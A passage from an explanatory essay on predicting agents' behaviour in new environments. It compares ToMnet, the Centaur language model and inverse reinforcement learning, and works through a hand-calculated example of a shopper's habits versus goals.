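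A ToMnet trained on one species predicted less well when Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on another. The formula indicates the size of the penalty. After one observed move, an ideal predictor with the right prior has an expected log loss of 1.60 on agents with $\alpha = 3$, hardly better than the 1.61 for blind guessing. A predictor that wrongly applies the prior for $\alpha = 0.01$ has an expected loss of 3.50 on the same agents, because it is nearly certain that they will repeat their first move. When the researchers trained a single ToMnet on both species, it learned to identify the species from its moves.

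The next agents had goals. Each board had four objects, and each agent valued one of them far more than the rest, received a penalty of 0.01 for every move and planned its route by value iteration. ToMnet had to predict an agent's behaviour on a new board after seeing it elsewhere. Its predictions improved with the number of past observations. With none, it still predicted that agents would move out of corners and take an object if it was the only one they could reach. With a two-number character embedding, ToMnet placed agents that preferred the same object close together, even when it was trained only to predict the next action. So a direct model can learn to represent something like a goal because that improves its predictions.

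Rabinowitz and colleagues then raised the penalty for each move to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents, which led those agents to take nearby objects. Given an example of an agent walking a long way to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the orange object on a new board from any starting square. Given an example of an agent taking the nearest object, it mostly predicted that the agent would take a nearby object again. ToMnet learned from examples to distinguish preference from effort, a distinction that the analyst builds into the naive utility calculus.

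### Trained neural agents

A harder test used agents that were themselves neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward). They earned the most reward by visiting a marked subgoal first and then taking a preferred object. Some could not see the maze, some saw a 5-by-5 window of squares around them but had no memory, and the rest had both the window and a memory. ToMnet saw the whole maze. It trained on 120 agents and was tested on 120 others. Each set came from only 30 separately trained networks, because Rabinowitz and colleagues made four versions of each network by relabelling the objects it saw, which changed its apparent preference.

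The table shows the losses on the test agents with different parts of ToMnet in place. Blind guessing would again give a loss of 1.61 for the next action.

| Parts in use | Next action | Object taken | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

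Most of the gain in predicting the object came from the character net, which makes sense because preferences last from one episode to the next. The loss on next actions was almost the same for the training agents (0.72) as for new ones, so ToMnet had not merely memorised individuals. When the researchers shuffled the character embeddings among the agents, the loss rose to 1.69, which is worse than guessing.

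ToMnet also revealed a pattern its makers had not known about. When trained with a penalty that kept its embeddings simple, it sorted the agents that had sight but no memory into two groups, those that explored mazes by keeping to the left-hand wall and those that kept to the right. An analyst listing candidate goals would probably not have included these behaviours, because they are habits rather than goals.

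The test mazes again came from the generator that made the training mazes, so every board had 11 by 11 squares, at most six randomly placed walls, four objects and a subgoal. The test agents also had the same designs and training as the agents ToMnet learned from. These results don't show how ToMnet would do on a larger board or with a kind of obstacle it had never seen.

### Predicting false beliefs

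One experiment did go beyond what ToMnet had seen. When an agent reached the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four other objects would swap places. If this happened outside the agent's view, the agent carried on as if nothing had changed. Psychologists test whether children understand such mistakes with the Sally-Anne task, in which someone moves Sally's toy while she is away and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

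Rabinowitz and colleagues built a maze version of the Sally-Anne false-belief test. They led an agent past its preferred object to a subgoal, then either swapped the objects or left them in place. The agent became much less likely to turn back towards the old location if it could see the swap, but its next move was unaffected if the swap was out of sight. Their model, ToMnet, predicted both patterns even though it was shown every swap. In a broader test on randomly generated mazes, it didn't learn a sharp enough limit to the agent's vision, and predicted that distant swaps would affect the agent somewhat more than they did.

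The researchers then retrained ToMnet on recordings without any swaps, and its predictions followed essentially the same pattern. The agents in the recordings had still learned to act in mazes with swaps, so swaps were new only to ToMnet. It had never seen objects move where an agent couldn't see them, yet it correctly predicted that the agent would not react.

The network may not have needed a concept of belief to predict correctly what agents do after a distant swap. In ordinary episodes, agents with a narrow view behave the same way whatever lies beyond it. A network that has learned to ignore distant squares when predicting their next move will also ignore a swap there. The board after a swap is also an ordinary board, with objects in random places, and only the way it came about is unusual. Lacking a concept of belief would hardly matter for prediction, since the forecast was right.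 This explanation suggests that a direct model can cope with an unfamiliar event if regularities it has already learned determine the outcome.

To get explicit predictions of the agents' beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they thought each object was and trained ToMnet to predict those reports. They concede that this method will probably not scale in its current form, because a real observer rarely has access to what others believe.

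### Language models trained on human choices

ToMnet was trained only on gridworlds. A large language model offers a much broader starting point because it has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it about what people do and why. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned one such model into Centaur, a predictor of human choices.

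Researchers collected data from 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose. They then trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to predict the choices. They left the original parameters unchanged, added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total, and computed the loss only on the human responses. This is behaviour cloning, but the input includes the participant's earlier choices, which can serve the same purpose as ToMnet's past episodes.

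Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments, and then on altered or unfamiliar experiments. These are the log losses for Centaur, Llama without the extra training, and specialised models from cognitive science.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
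| Choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The task with a new story is the two-step task. In the usual version, a participant picks a spaceship that normally flies to one planet but sometimes to another, and then looks for treasure there. The new version has magic carpets, which changes the wording but not the structure of the decision. The three-option task does change the structure, but fairly mildly, because the training data included tasks with two options and tasks with more than three. The 160 experiments included no logical reasoning, but the text on which Llama first trained probably did.

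Centaur's advantage over the specialised models is also hard to interpret as an advantage over goal models, because many of the specialised models describe learning or risky choice in a single kind of experiment and do not infer a goal and plan with it. The closest is the model for the two-step task, which combines planning with a tendency to repeat rewarded choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) adds that the comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because researchers normally fit them to each participant separately.

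### What Centaur's predictions rely on

Some critics suspect that Centaur also has a copycat problem. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu report that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices. Centaur still beat specialised models when given no description of the task, but on other tasks it did worse than such models when given no history of choices.

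Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur did best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two of the four when only the choices remained. Its predictions were significantly worse than with the original text in every case, so it makes some use of the task description.

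Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. Their test, which uses an order to choose the letter J, is weaker evidence than it seems, because the choices in the text came from people who had never received that order and often chose something else. A sensible forecaster who saw participants ignoring an instruction would also stop expecting them to follow it. A better test would give real people new instructions and have Centaur predict their first few choices, before there were any earlier choices to copy.

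A forecaster can reasonably use a person's past choices, but the old pattern may end when the environment changes. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one of two options gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds reverse halfway through. Imagine a player who makes 100 choices and switches once, soon after the reversal. A model that always gives a probability of 0.95 to "same as last time" will rank the player's actual choice first in 98 of the 99 choices after the first one, with an average log loss of 0.08. Its only error is at the switch, the one point where the player's behaviour shows the change in the environment.

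Namazova and colleagues therefore also let the models play alone, feeding each model its own choices instead of a person's. In the reversal game, Centaur was better than Llama at predicting choices, which came from a simple learning model rather than people. But when Centaur played alone, it adapted to the reversal less well, and in some runs it never switched at all. In a second game, people explored more when they had more turns left to use what they learned. Centaur did not reproduce this when it played alone.

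Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same kind of game. Centaur scored an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. The two results are compatible, because a model can match people's total score and overall tendency to explore without adjusting to the number of turns left the way people do.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to discover a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. The test was not in Centaur's training data, and a specialised model did better than Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at doing the test itself. Centaur kept to old rules, and lost track of correct ones, substantially more often than people do. This counts against Binz and colleagues' claim that Centaur generalises to new tasks, though it is only one task, and they found that Centaur predicted well on several others.

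Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing a mechanism behind it. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) contends that Centaur does the same task in every experiment, continuing a story about a participant, but accepts that models like it may get better at predicting such stories. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) observes that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice in the two-step task. Yet its simulated players, like the human ones, include some who seem to plan, some who seem to repeat rewarded choices and some who mix the two. This counts in Centaur's favour if the aim is to forecast behaviour, because a direct model has reproduced the signs of planning without a built-in planner.

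Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, reports critics' complaint that Centaur recalls far more digits than people do. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the part of people guessing other players' moves in economic games. It guessed right 64% of the time when the other players were human and 35% when they were artificial agents. Human participants had also been worse at predicting artificial agents, so Binz and colleagues count the result as a success.

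## A worked example: one shopper before and after the street changes

A man leaves home every morning and buys breakfast at one of two shops. A bakery is three minutes to the left of his door, and a grocer is five minutes to the right. Over five days he turns right four times and left once. The numbers are invented, and the problem is small enough to work out both kinds of prediction by hand. We assume that he visits exactly one shop each day and that one day's choice doesn't affect the next.

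### Two forecasts for an unchanged street

The simplest direct model is a tally of his turns. A raw tally gives right a probability of 4/5, but raw tallies are risky when there is little data. After a single day, this one would have given probability 1 to whichever turn he had just made, with an infinite log loss if he then did the other. Add-one smoothing avoids this by counting each turn once more than it happened:

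$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{4+1}{5+2} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 0.71.$$

For the goal model, let the utility of a trip be the value of the shop minus the minutes it takes to get there, and set $\beta = 1$. With only two actions, softmax rationality depends on a single difference:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{left}})\right)}.$$

The observer considers three hypotheses about what the man likes.

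| Hypothesis | Value of grocer | Value of bakery | Utility of right | Utility of left | P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: prefers the grocer | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0.881 |
| H2: prefers the bakery | 6 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 0.002 |
| H3: likes both equally | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 0.119 |

If he prefers the grocer, the probability of four right turns and one left, in the order they happened, is 0.881⁴ × 0.119 = 0.0717. If he likes both shops equally, it is 0.119⁴ × 0.881 = 0.00018, and if he prefers the bakery, it is about 4 in 100 billion. With equal priors, the posterior probability that he prefers the grocer is therefore 0.998. That figure is only relative to the other two hypotheses.

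The goal model predicts a right turn on the sixth day with probability 0.88, and the tally predicts it with probability 0.71. If the man really turns right 80% of the time, the expected log losses are 0.53 for the goal model and 0.52 for the tally. The two methods therefore predict almost equally well as long as the street stays the same.

### The shops swap sides

Now the shops change sides, each keeping its distance from his door. The grocer is five minutes to the left and the bakery three minutes to the right. A man who prefers the grocer now gets 3 points from turning right and 5 from turning left, so he turns right with probability 0.119. The goal model's prediction is

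$$0.998 \times 0.119 + 0.002 \times 0.881 \approx 0.12.$$

The tally still gives 0.71, since nothing in it refers to the shops.

Developmental psychologists use the same swap to test what infants expect. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes*, describe a study by Woodward in which six-month-olds repeatedly saw a hand reach for one of two objects. After the objects changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand took the old path to the new object than when it took a new path to the old one. Daum and colleagues then showed 24 nine-month-olds a cartoon fish that swam behind a screen and came out next to one of two toys. After a swap, the infants' looking times again suggested that they expected the fish to go to the same toy. But their eye movements while the fish was hidden did not anticipate this, and if anything went to the old location, so an observer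 can apparently hold something like both forecasts at once. The two measures both followed the toy only after the third birthday.

Which forecast is correct depends on why the shopper was turning right. Over many such mornings, the goal model has the lower average log loss only if he turns left more than about 61% of the time after the swap.

### Letting a habit compete with the goals

He may just have a habit of turning right. We can allow for this with a fourth hypothesis, H4, under which he turns right with probability 0.9 wherever the shops are. The probability of the five observed turns under H4 is 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.0656, close to the 0.0717 under the hypothesis that he prefers the grocer. With equal priors on all four hypotheses, the preference for the grocer now has a posterior probability of 0.52 and the habit 0.48.

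Goals and habits can share one model because each hypothesis only has to supply a probability for each turn. The goal hypotheses recalculate theirs when the street changes, while the habit hypothesis keeps the same one. After the swap, the weighted average is

$$0.522 \times 0.119 + 0.477 \times 0.900 + 0.001 \times 0.881 \approx 0.49.$$

These are the log losses on the first morning after the swap.

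| Predictor | P(right) | Loss if he turns left | Loss if he turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally of turns | 0.71 | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| Goals only | 0.12 | 0.13 | 2.11 |
| Goals and habit | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

On that first morning the combined model does no better than a coin toss, which would give a loss of 0.69 whichever way the man turned, but it avoids the large loss of 2.11 and learns quickly. If the man turns left, the probability that he prefers the grocer rises from 0.52 to 0.91, and the forecast probability of a right turn the next day falls to 0.19. The tally of turns would favour left only after four left turns. If the man turns right, the probability that he is following a habit rises to 0.87, and the forecast probability of a right turn the next day is 0.80.

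Without the habit hypothesis, the goal model treats a right turn as a mistake and assigns a probability of only 0.13 to another the next day. If the shopper keeps turning right, it attributes the turns to his tastes. After three in a row, it assigns equal probability to two possibilities: that he prefers the grocer, and that he likes both shops equally and so goes to the nearer one. If he is acting out of habit, both explanations are wrong, and the next change to the street will reveal the error.

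More observation before the swap would hardly have helped, because the two hypotheses give nearly the same probability of a right turn on the old street (0.88 for the preference for the grocer, 0.90 for the habit). Fifty days at the same rate, with 40 right turns, would favour the preference by only 2.4 to 1. After the swap, the hypotheses predict nearly opposite behaviour, so a single left turn multiplies the odds in favour of the preference by 8.8.

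*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes a larger comparison of this kind, using an object moved around a gridworld with four coloured balloons. Under each agent hypothesis, the object aims for one balloon and usually takes a best step towards it. Under the device hypotheses, it reacts only to the kind of square in front of it and its last move, which gives 24 possible situations. The device model counts which moves followed each situation, and its predictions are equivalent to add-one smoothing. The shopper's tally is the same rule with only one situation and two moves.

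When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the total log loss was 18.0 for the device model and 37.5 for the agent model. When it went straight to a balloon, the losses were 18.2 and 11.3, which makes an agent about 940 times as probable as a device. In another run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The loss was 30.3 for an agent model that allowed changes of goal, 64.5 for the device model and 92.1 for an agent model with a fixed goal. Whether the object was classified as an agent therefore depended on which agent models were included. Orseau and colleagues used these losses to classify finished paths, and did not move the balloons and predict what the object would do next.

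With only five days of shopping as data, the forecast also depends on the prior and on how we model the habit. Orseau and colleagues give half of the prior probability to agents and half to devices. Equal priors on the shopper's four hypotheses instead give three quarters to goals. Splitting the prior evenly between goals and habit would change the forecast after the swap from 0.49 to 0.69. The habit's rate of 0.9 is also a guess. If the tally, which has to learn the rate from the data, replaces the fixed habit, the forecast with equal priors is 0.31.

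### How likely is a habit?

Some evidence about the prior comes from rats. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews experiments with a plus-shaped maze. During training, the rat always starts from the north arm and finds food in the west arm, so it could be learning to turn right or to go to a particular place. The experimenter then starts it from the south arm, where a right turn leads away from the food's usual place. After limited training most rats go to the place, but after extensive training most repeat the turn. Stress also makes the turn more common. However, rats that have to swim through the maze do not always prefer the place at first, and some studies find the shift with training only in males. Researchers disputed which kind of learning is more natural to rats until they accepted that it depends on the conditions.

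The observer should therefore give the shopper's habit more weight if he has lived on the street for years than if he moved in last week. The five recorded days do not show how long he has lived there. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) argues that watching daily behaviour cannot reliably separate habits from goals. It instead collects 571 habits for simulated people from questionnaires, psychological studies and existing datasets.

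People seem to give habit too little weight when they predict a route. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 adults a commuter who took the same route home either two or eight times before a shortcut opened. After two trips, 94% predicted that the commuter would take the shortcut, and after eight trips 86% still did. Gershman and colleagues compare this with studies of virtual mazes, in which most people who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and a commuter on a map may know about a shortcut that someone inside a maze fails to notice.

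People expected habit more readily in a story about a door. Colleagues warn a man starting a new job that his office door knob jams if he turns it anticlockwise, the way he turns the knobs at home. On a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise), the average prediction of which way he would turn it was 41. In a later version, the average was 33 when he was in a hurry and 64 when he hesitated first. Similarly, an observer who sees the shopper running for a train could reasonably raise the probability of the habit.

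### Counting shops instead of turns

The tally of turns failed after the swap partly because it counted turns rather than shops. An observer who counts shops has seen four visits to the grocer and one to the bakery, so add-one smoothing gives the grocer a probability of 5/7. After the swap, this model predicts a left turn with probability 0.71, and its log loss is only 0.34 if the man turns left. It contains no values or costs and does no planning. Predicting well after the swap therefore doesn't prove that a model has inferred a goal and planned with it.

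The original version of the rat experiment had a similar problem. The experimenters marked the food's position with a single reflective disc and then moved the disc to the other side of the room. Goodman points out that a rat following the disc might have learned only to run towards it, which is a simple response to a cue. In later versions, experimenters placed several objects around the maze.

Roadworks can make the tally of shops and the goal model predict different choices. In this example, the shops are back where they started, but roadworks have lengthened the walk to the grocer from five minutes to nine. The tally of shops still gives the grocer a probability of 0.71. A man who prefers the grocer now gets 10 − 9 = 1 point from going there and 3 from the bakery, so the goal model gives the grocer a probability of 0.12. If he goes to the bakery, the tally's loss is 1.25 and the goal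 model's is 0.13.

The goal model can make this prediction because it includes the length of each walk, but all its hypotheses subtract one point per minute of walking. As with the apple and the banana, the observer cannot separate the man's tastes from his dislike of walking using his choices so far. *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness* uses a separate parameter for this dislike. Suppose the man doesn't mind walking at all and values the grocer 2 points more than the bakery. He would then turn right with probability 0.88 before the swap and 0.12 after it, exactly like the man who prefers the grocer in the table. The grocer was two minutes farther away than the bakery in both cases, so the observer could not distinguish the two men on either street. With the roadworks, the grocer is six minutes farther. The man who doesn't mind walking still turns right with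 probability 0.88, but the other man does so with probability 0.12. The observer can safely carry the man's goal over to the new distances only after seeing choices that distinguish these two possibilities.

### When the shopper doesn't know about the roadworks

So far the man has known about every change as soon as the observer did. If he hasn't heard about the roadworks when he leaves home, he still thinks the grocer is five minutes away, so a man who prefers the grocer turns right with probability 0.88 instead of 0.12. As with the cyclist who couldn't see the barrier, the goal model has to plan with his map, not the observer's.

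*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does this in much the same way as the food-truck model, by calculating the cost of each plan from the state the agent believes it is in. If the observer thinks there is an even chance the shopper has heard the news, the forecast for a shopper who prefers the grocer is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.50. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines, without assigning probabilities, which actions remain possible after a change, given what the observer does not know about the agent's model of the world.

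A right turn on the first morning of the roadworks would not show whether the man did not know about them or was acting out of habit, since its probability is 0.88 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. The second morning is more informative because he has by then walked past the roadworks. The probability that he turns right again is 0.12 if he prefers the grocer and minds the extra minutes, but still 0.90 if he is acting out of habit.

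## When an inferred goal should carry over

The argument for carrying an inferred goal over to a new environment has five premises: the agent still wants the same thing, it plans afresh instead of repeating a routine, it knows about the change, the observer has an accurate model of the new environment, and the agent's past behaviour narrows down its reward function enough to determine the new prediction. Any one of these can fail while the others hold.

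### Five ways for the argument to fail

Sometimes a change of environment also changes the goal. Suppose the cyclist rides to the library every Saturday because her flat has no internet connection, and she stops when she moves to a flat that has one. A model that had inferred "wants to reach the library" would still predict a route there from the new flat. "Wants to get online" would have carried over correctly, but watching her ride doesn't reveal which goal she has. Experiments on transfer usually exclude this problem by design. For example, the tests in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) change either the simulated agent's dynamics or its surroundings, but keep its goal the same.

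Even a correctly inferred goal can give the wrong prediction when an agent acts out of habit. A man who moved house last week might leave work and drive to his old address. He wants to go home and knows where home is, but he drives without planning the route. A record of his past turns would predict this mistake, as with the heavily trained rats.

Suppose a commuter's 8:10 train starts leaving at 8:00 today. She hasn't heard about the change, so she plans sensibly around the old timetable and arrives at 8:05. A policy copied from her past behaviour predicts this correctly, but it will probably be wrong tomorrow, when she is likely to know the new time.

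The observer may also lack information. After the flood, the cyclist might cross the canal by a footbridge that opened last month. If the observer's map doesn't include the bridge, the goal model will confidently predict that the cyclist takes the hill, and the observer can't detect the mistake from the calculation.

The last premise requires the observer to know only the part of the reward function that the new choice depends on. If the hill is the only way left to reach the library, it hardly matters how much the cyclist disliked the canal. But if someone starts a ferry that costs £3, ten Saturdays of free cycling give no evidence of how much she would pay to save five minutes.

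### Is a reward function the better description?

Researchers often justify goal-based transfer by citing Ng and Russell, who set out some of the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. They described the reward function, rather than the policy, as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). This claim is an unproven assumption, and course slides from McGill University (2024) list it as a presupposition.

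A gridworld illustrates the claim about succinctness. On an 11-by-11 board, a policy that gives one of four directions for every square takes 2 bits per square, or 242 bits. Naming one of the 121 squares as the goal takes about 7 bits. If the walls move, the policy may need another 242 bits, while the goal stays the same. However, predicting moves from a goal also requires a map and a planner, so the bits needed to describe them should be counted too. An observer who predicts many agents on many boards can describe the planner once and reuse it. For one agent on one board, the policy may be shorter than the goal, map and planner combined.

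The policy is also shorter when the agent isn't pursuing an outcome. "Always move right" takes 2 bits, and a reward of one point for every move to the right would only restate the rule, like Shah's utility function. The same is true of "keep to the left-hand wall", a rule that some of ToMnet's agents follow and that applies in any maze. For such agents, the policy is also the more transferable description.

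Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, themselves identified the main difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions fits any one policy. A reward of zero everywhere fits all of them. To describe the set, label the agent's chosen action in each state $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, let $R$ list the reward of each state, and let $\gamma$ now stand for the discount factor, the weight of a reward that comes one step later. The agent's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

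$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state to an agent that keeps following the policy. The condition therefore requires the chosen action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any alternative would. Many rewards satisfy this condition, so Ng and Russell prefer those that clearly separate the best action from the next best, and those that are small and nonzero in only a few states. The second preference is part of the reason the reward they recover is succinct.

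### Why one environment is not enough

That condition depends on the transition probabilities, so a reward can fit perfectly in one environment and fail in the next. Suppose an observer wrongly infers that the cyclist gains an extra 8 points for turning left at the fork and loses an extra 8 for leaving the towpath. Before the flood, the two cancel, so the canal route is still worth 10 points and the hill 5, and the observer could not detect the error from any number of Saturday rides. After the flood, turning left leads to the barrier, so she would gain the 8 points and not lose them, because she never reaches the towpath. If the trip to the barrier and back takes two minutes, going there first and then taking the hill is worth 8 − 2 + 5 = 11 points, against 5 for the hill alone. The model therefore predicts that she will ride to the barrier, return to the fork, and turn left again for another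 8 points.

This kind of addition is called potential shaping. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, the shaped reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

gives the same optimal behaviour as $r$ under the transition rules $T$. Under new rules $T'$, an error remains, equal to

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \left[T(s' \mid s,a) - T'(s' \mid s,a)\right]\Phi(s').$$

For the cyclist, $\gamma$ is 1, $\Phi$ is 8 on the towpath and 0 elsewhere, and the remaining error is the 8 points for turning left. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) attributes the failure of many learned rewards in new environments to this dependence on the old dynamics.

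*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of behavioural models, nobody can guarantee that a learned reward transfers robustly, even if the transition rules or the discount factor change only slightly. However, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned in a single environment still transfers after small changes. The formula for the error suggests how both results can hold. A small change in $T$ causes little error if $\Phi$ is small, but $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large unless something limits it, and the second paper only considers rewards within fixed bounds. A Bayesian observer can impose a similar limit with a prior that makes large, arbitrary bonuses improbable.

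Watching the agent in a second environment also helps, because additions that cancel in one may not cancel in the other. Seeing the cyclist once on a flooded Saturday would count heavily against the 8-point bonus. But the environments have to differ enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an agent with two states and two actions that wants to be in state 1. In one environment, its actions have no effect. In the other, choosing action 0 in state 0 makes it slightly more likely to stay there. If the increase is one percentage point, an agent following their version of softmax rationality takes that action with probability 0.498, compared with 0.502 for an agent with the opposite preference. An observer would need about 74,000 such choices, on average, to favour the true preference by 20 to 1. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to remain in state 1, the first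 agent chooses to remain with probability 0.66 and the second with probability 0.36.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the observer chooses which environments to watch the agent in. The algorithm first goes through the available environments in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it picks the environment where the agent's behaviour should reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods to learn an equally transferable reward. An observer who can't change the agent's environment can at least search existing records for days when conditions were unusual.

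### Averaging over the rewards that fit

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) addresses the case where a learner has evidence from only one environment and can't get more. The learner observes an expert with policy $\pi_E$ and has to act as the expert would want in an environment with different transition rules and possibly extra constraints. Copying $\pi_E$ gives no guidance in states the expert never visited. Planning with an inferred reward covers those states, but every reward in the feasible set (the rewards that would have produced $\pi_E$) is a candidate, and different candidates lead to different plans.

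Some earlier methods pick an arbitrary compatible reward, which can mislead badly, as the cyclist's bonus did. Others plan for the worst compatible reward, which can make the learner too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli choose the plan with the smallest average shortfall across a bounded part of the feasible set. Since the value of a fixed plan is linear in the reward, this is the same as planning once with the average reward, which they call the centroid.

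The average depends on the prior. The usual prior treats every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that this favours some policies over others. For example, if one door has a single box behind it and another has three, and each box's value is drawn independently from that range, the best box is behind the second door three times in four. Lazzati and Metelli replace this prior with one that gives every policy equal weight. That makes sense for their purpose, but a forecaster may want to keep the imbalance, because agents that care about what is in the boxes will open the second door more often.

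With the new prior, the centroid has a simple formula. For an expert who follows softmax rationality and visits every state, it is, up to rescaling,

$$\bar r(s,a) = \log \frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \pi_E(a' \mid s)}.$$

For an expert who always takes the best action, the algorithm assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions there. In unvisited states, it gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions.

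These formulas no longer contain the transition rules. If the shopper's state is just his position at the front door, his four right turns and one left give a reward of 0 for turning right and log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for turning left. These rewards stay the same after the shops swap sides, so the method still favours turning right, as the tally of turns does. An observer who gives every policy equal weight has dropped the assumption that made goals useful for transfer, which is that some goals are more plausible than others.

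Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. They used a 10-by-10 grid on which the expert moves right for a few squares and then stops. In the new environment, the controls are reversed, so pressing right moves the agent left. Planning with the centroid gave behaviour close to that of a policy designed to reproduce the expert's actions in the same squares as often as possible.

The best plan is not always pure repetition, though. If an expert presses right twice and then stays put, and the learner starts from the same square, the best plan for the centroid depends on the discount factor. At 0.7, it is to press right, step back and press right again, indefinitely. At 0.95, it is to travel to the expert's stopping square and stay there. The simulations illustrate what the method does but do not test whether it recovers what an expert wanted. The method so far works only where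 one can list every state.

Another reason not to use the centroid as a forecast is that it can predict a choice the agent would almost never make. Suppose a man is equally likely to be one of two types. One type values shop A at 10 and shop B at 0, the other values A at 0 and B at 10, and both value shop C at 6. The average values are 5, 5 and 6, so planning with the average reward leads to C. That is the safest choice for someone shopping on his behalf, but the man would almost always go to A or B. The posterior predictive averages the predictions instead of the rewards, and gives A and B a probability of about 0.49 each. Lazzati and Metelli show in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) that the best reward to choose depends on the application and may lie outside the feasible set.

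### What a direct model can learn from enough examples

A direct model trained on many agents in many environments can do without all this. Let $x$ stand for everything the predictor receives: the past behaviour $D$, the new environment $E'$ and the current situation $s$. Let $p(a \mid x)$ be the true probability of each action given that information, across the whole range of agents and environments, and let $q(a \mid x)$ be the model's prediction. The expected log loss is

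$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(a \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(a \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. The best predictor is therefore $p$, the posterior predictive for that range. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning* (2021) applies this standard result to learning across tasks. If every agent in the range plans with a fixed reward function that does not depend on the environment, then $p$ is the same posterior predictive that the goal model computes. In that case, a direct model that has learned perfectly and a goal model with the right prior and the right account of planning predict equally well.

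The direct model can also predict well when the premises fail, provided that they fail in the training examples too. If some agents follow routines, miss the news or change their minds when they move house, $p$ includes them in the right proportions. Suppose the three sets of tastes and the habit of turning right are equally common in a population of shoppers. A network trained on enough of their mornings, before and after swaps, would give the man who turned right on four days out of five a 0.49 probability of turning right after a swap. The model with explicit goals and a habit gives the same forecast.

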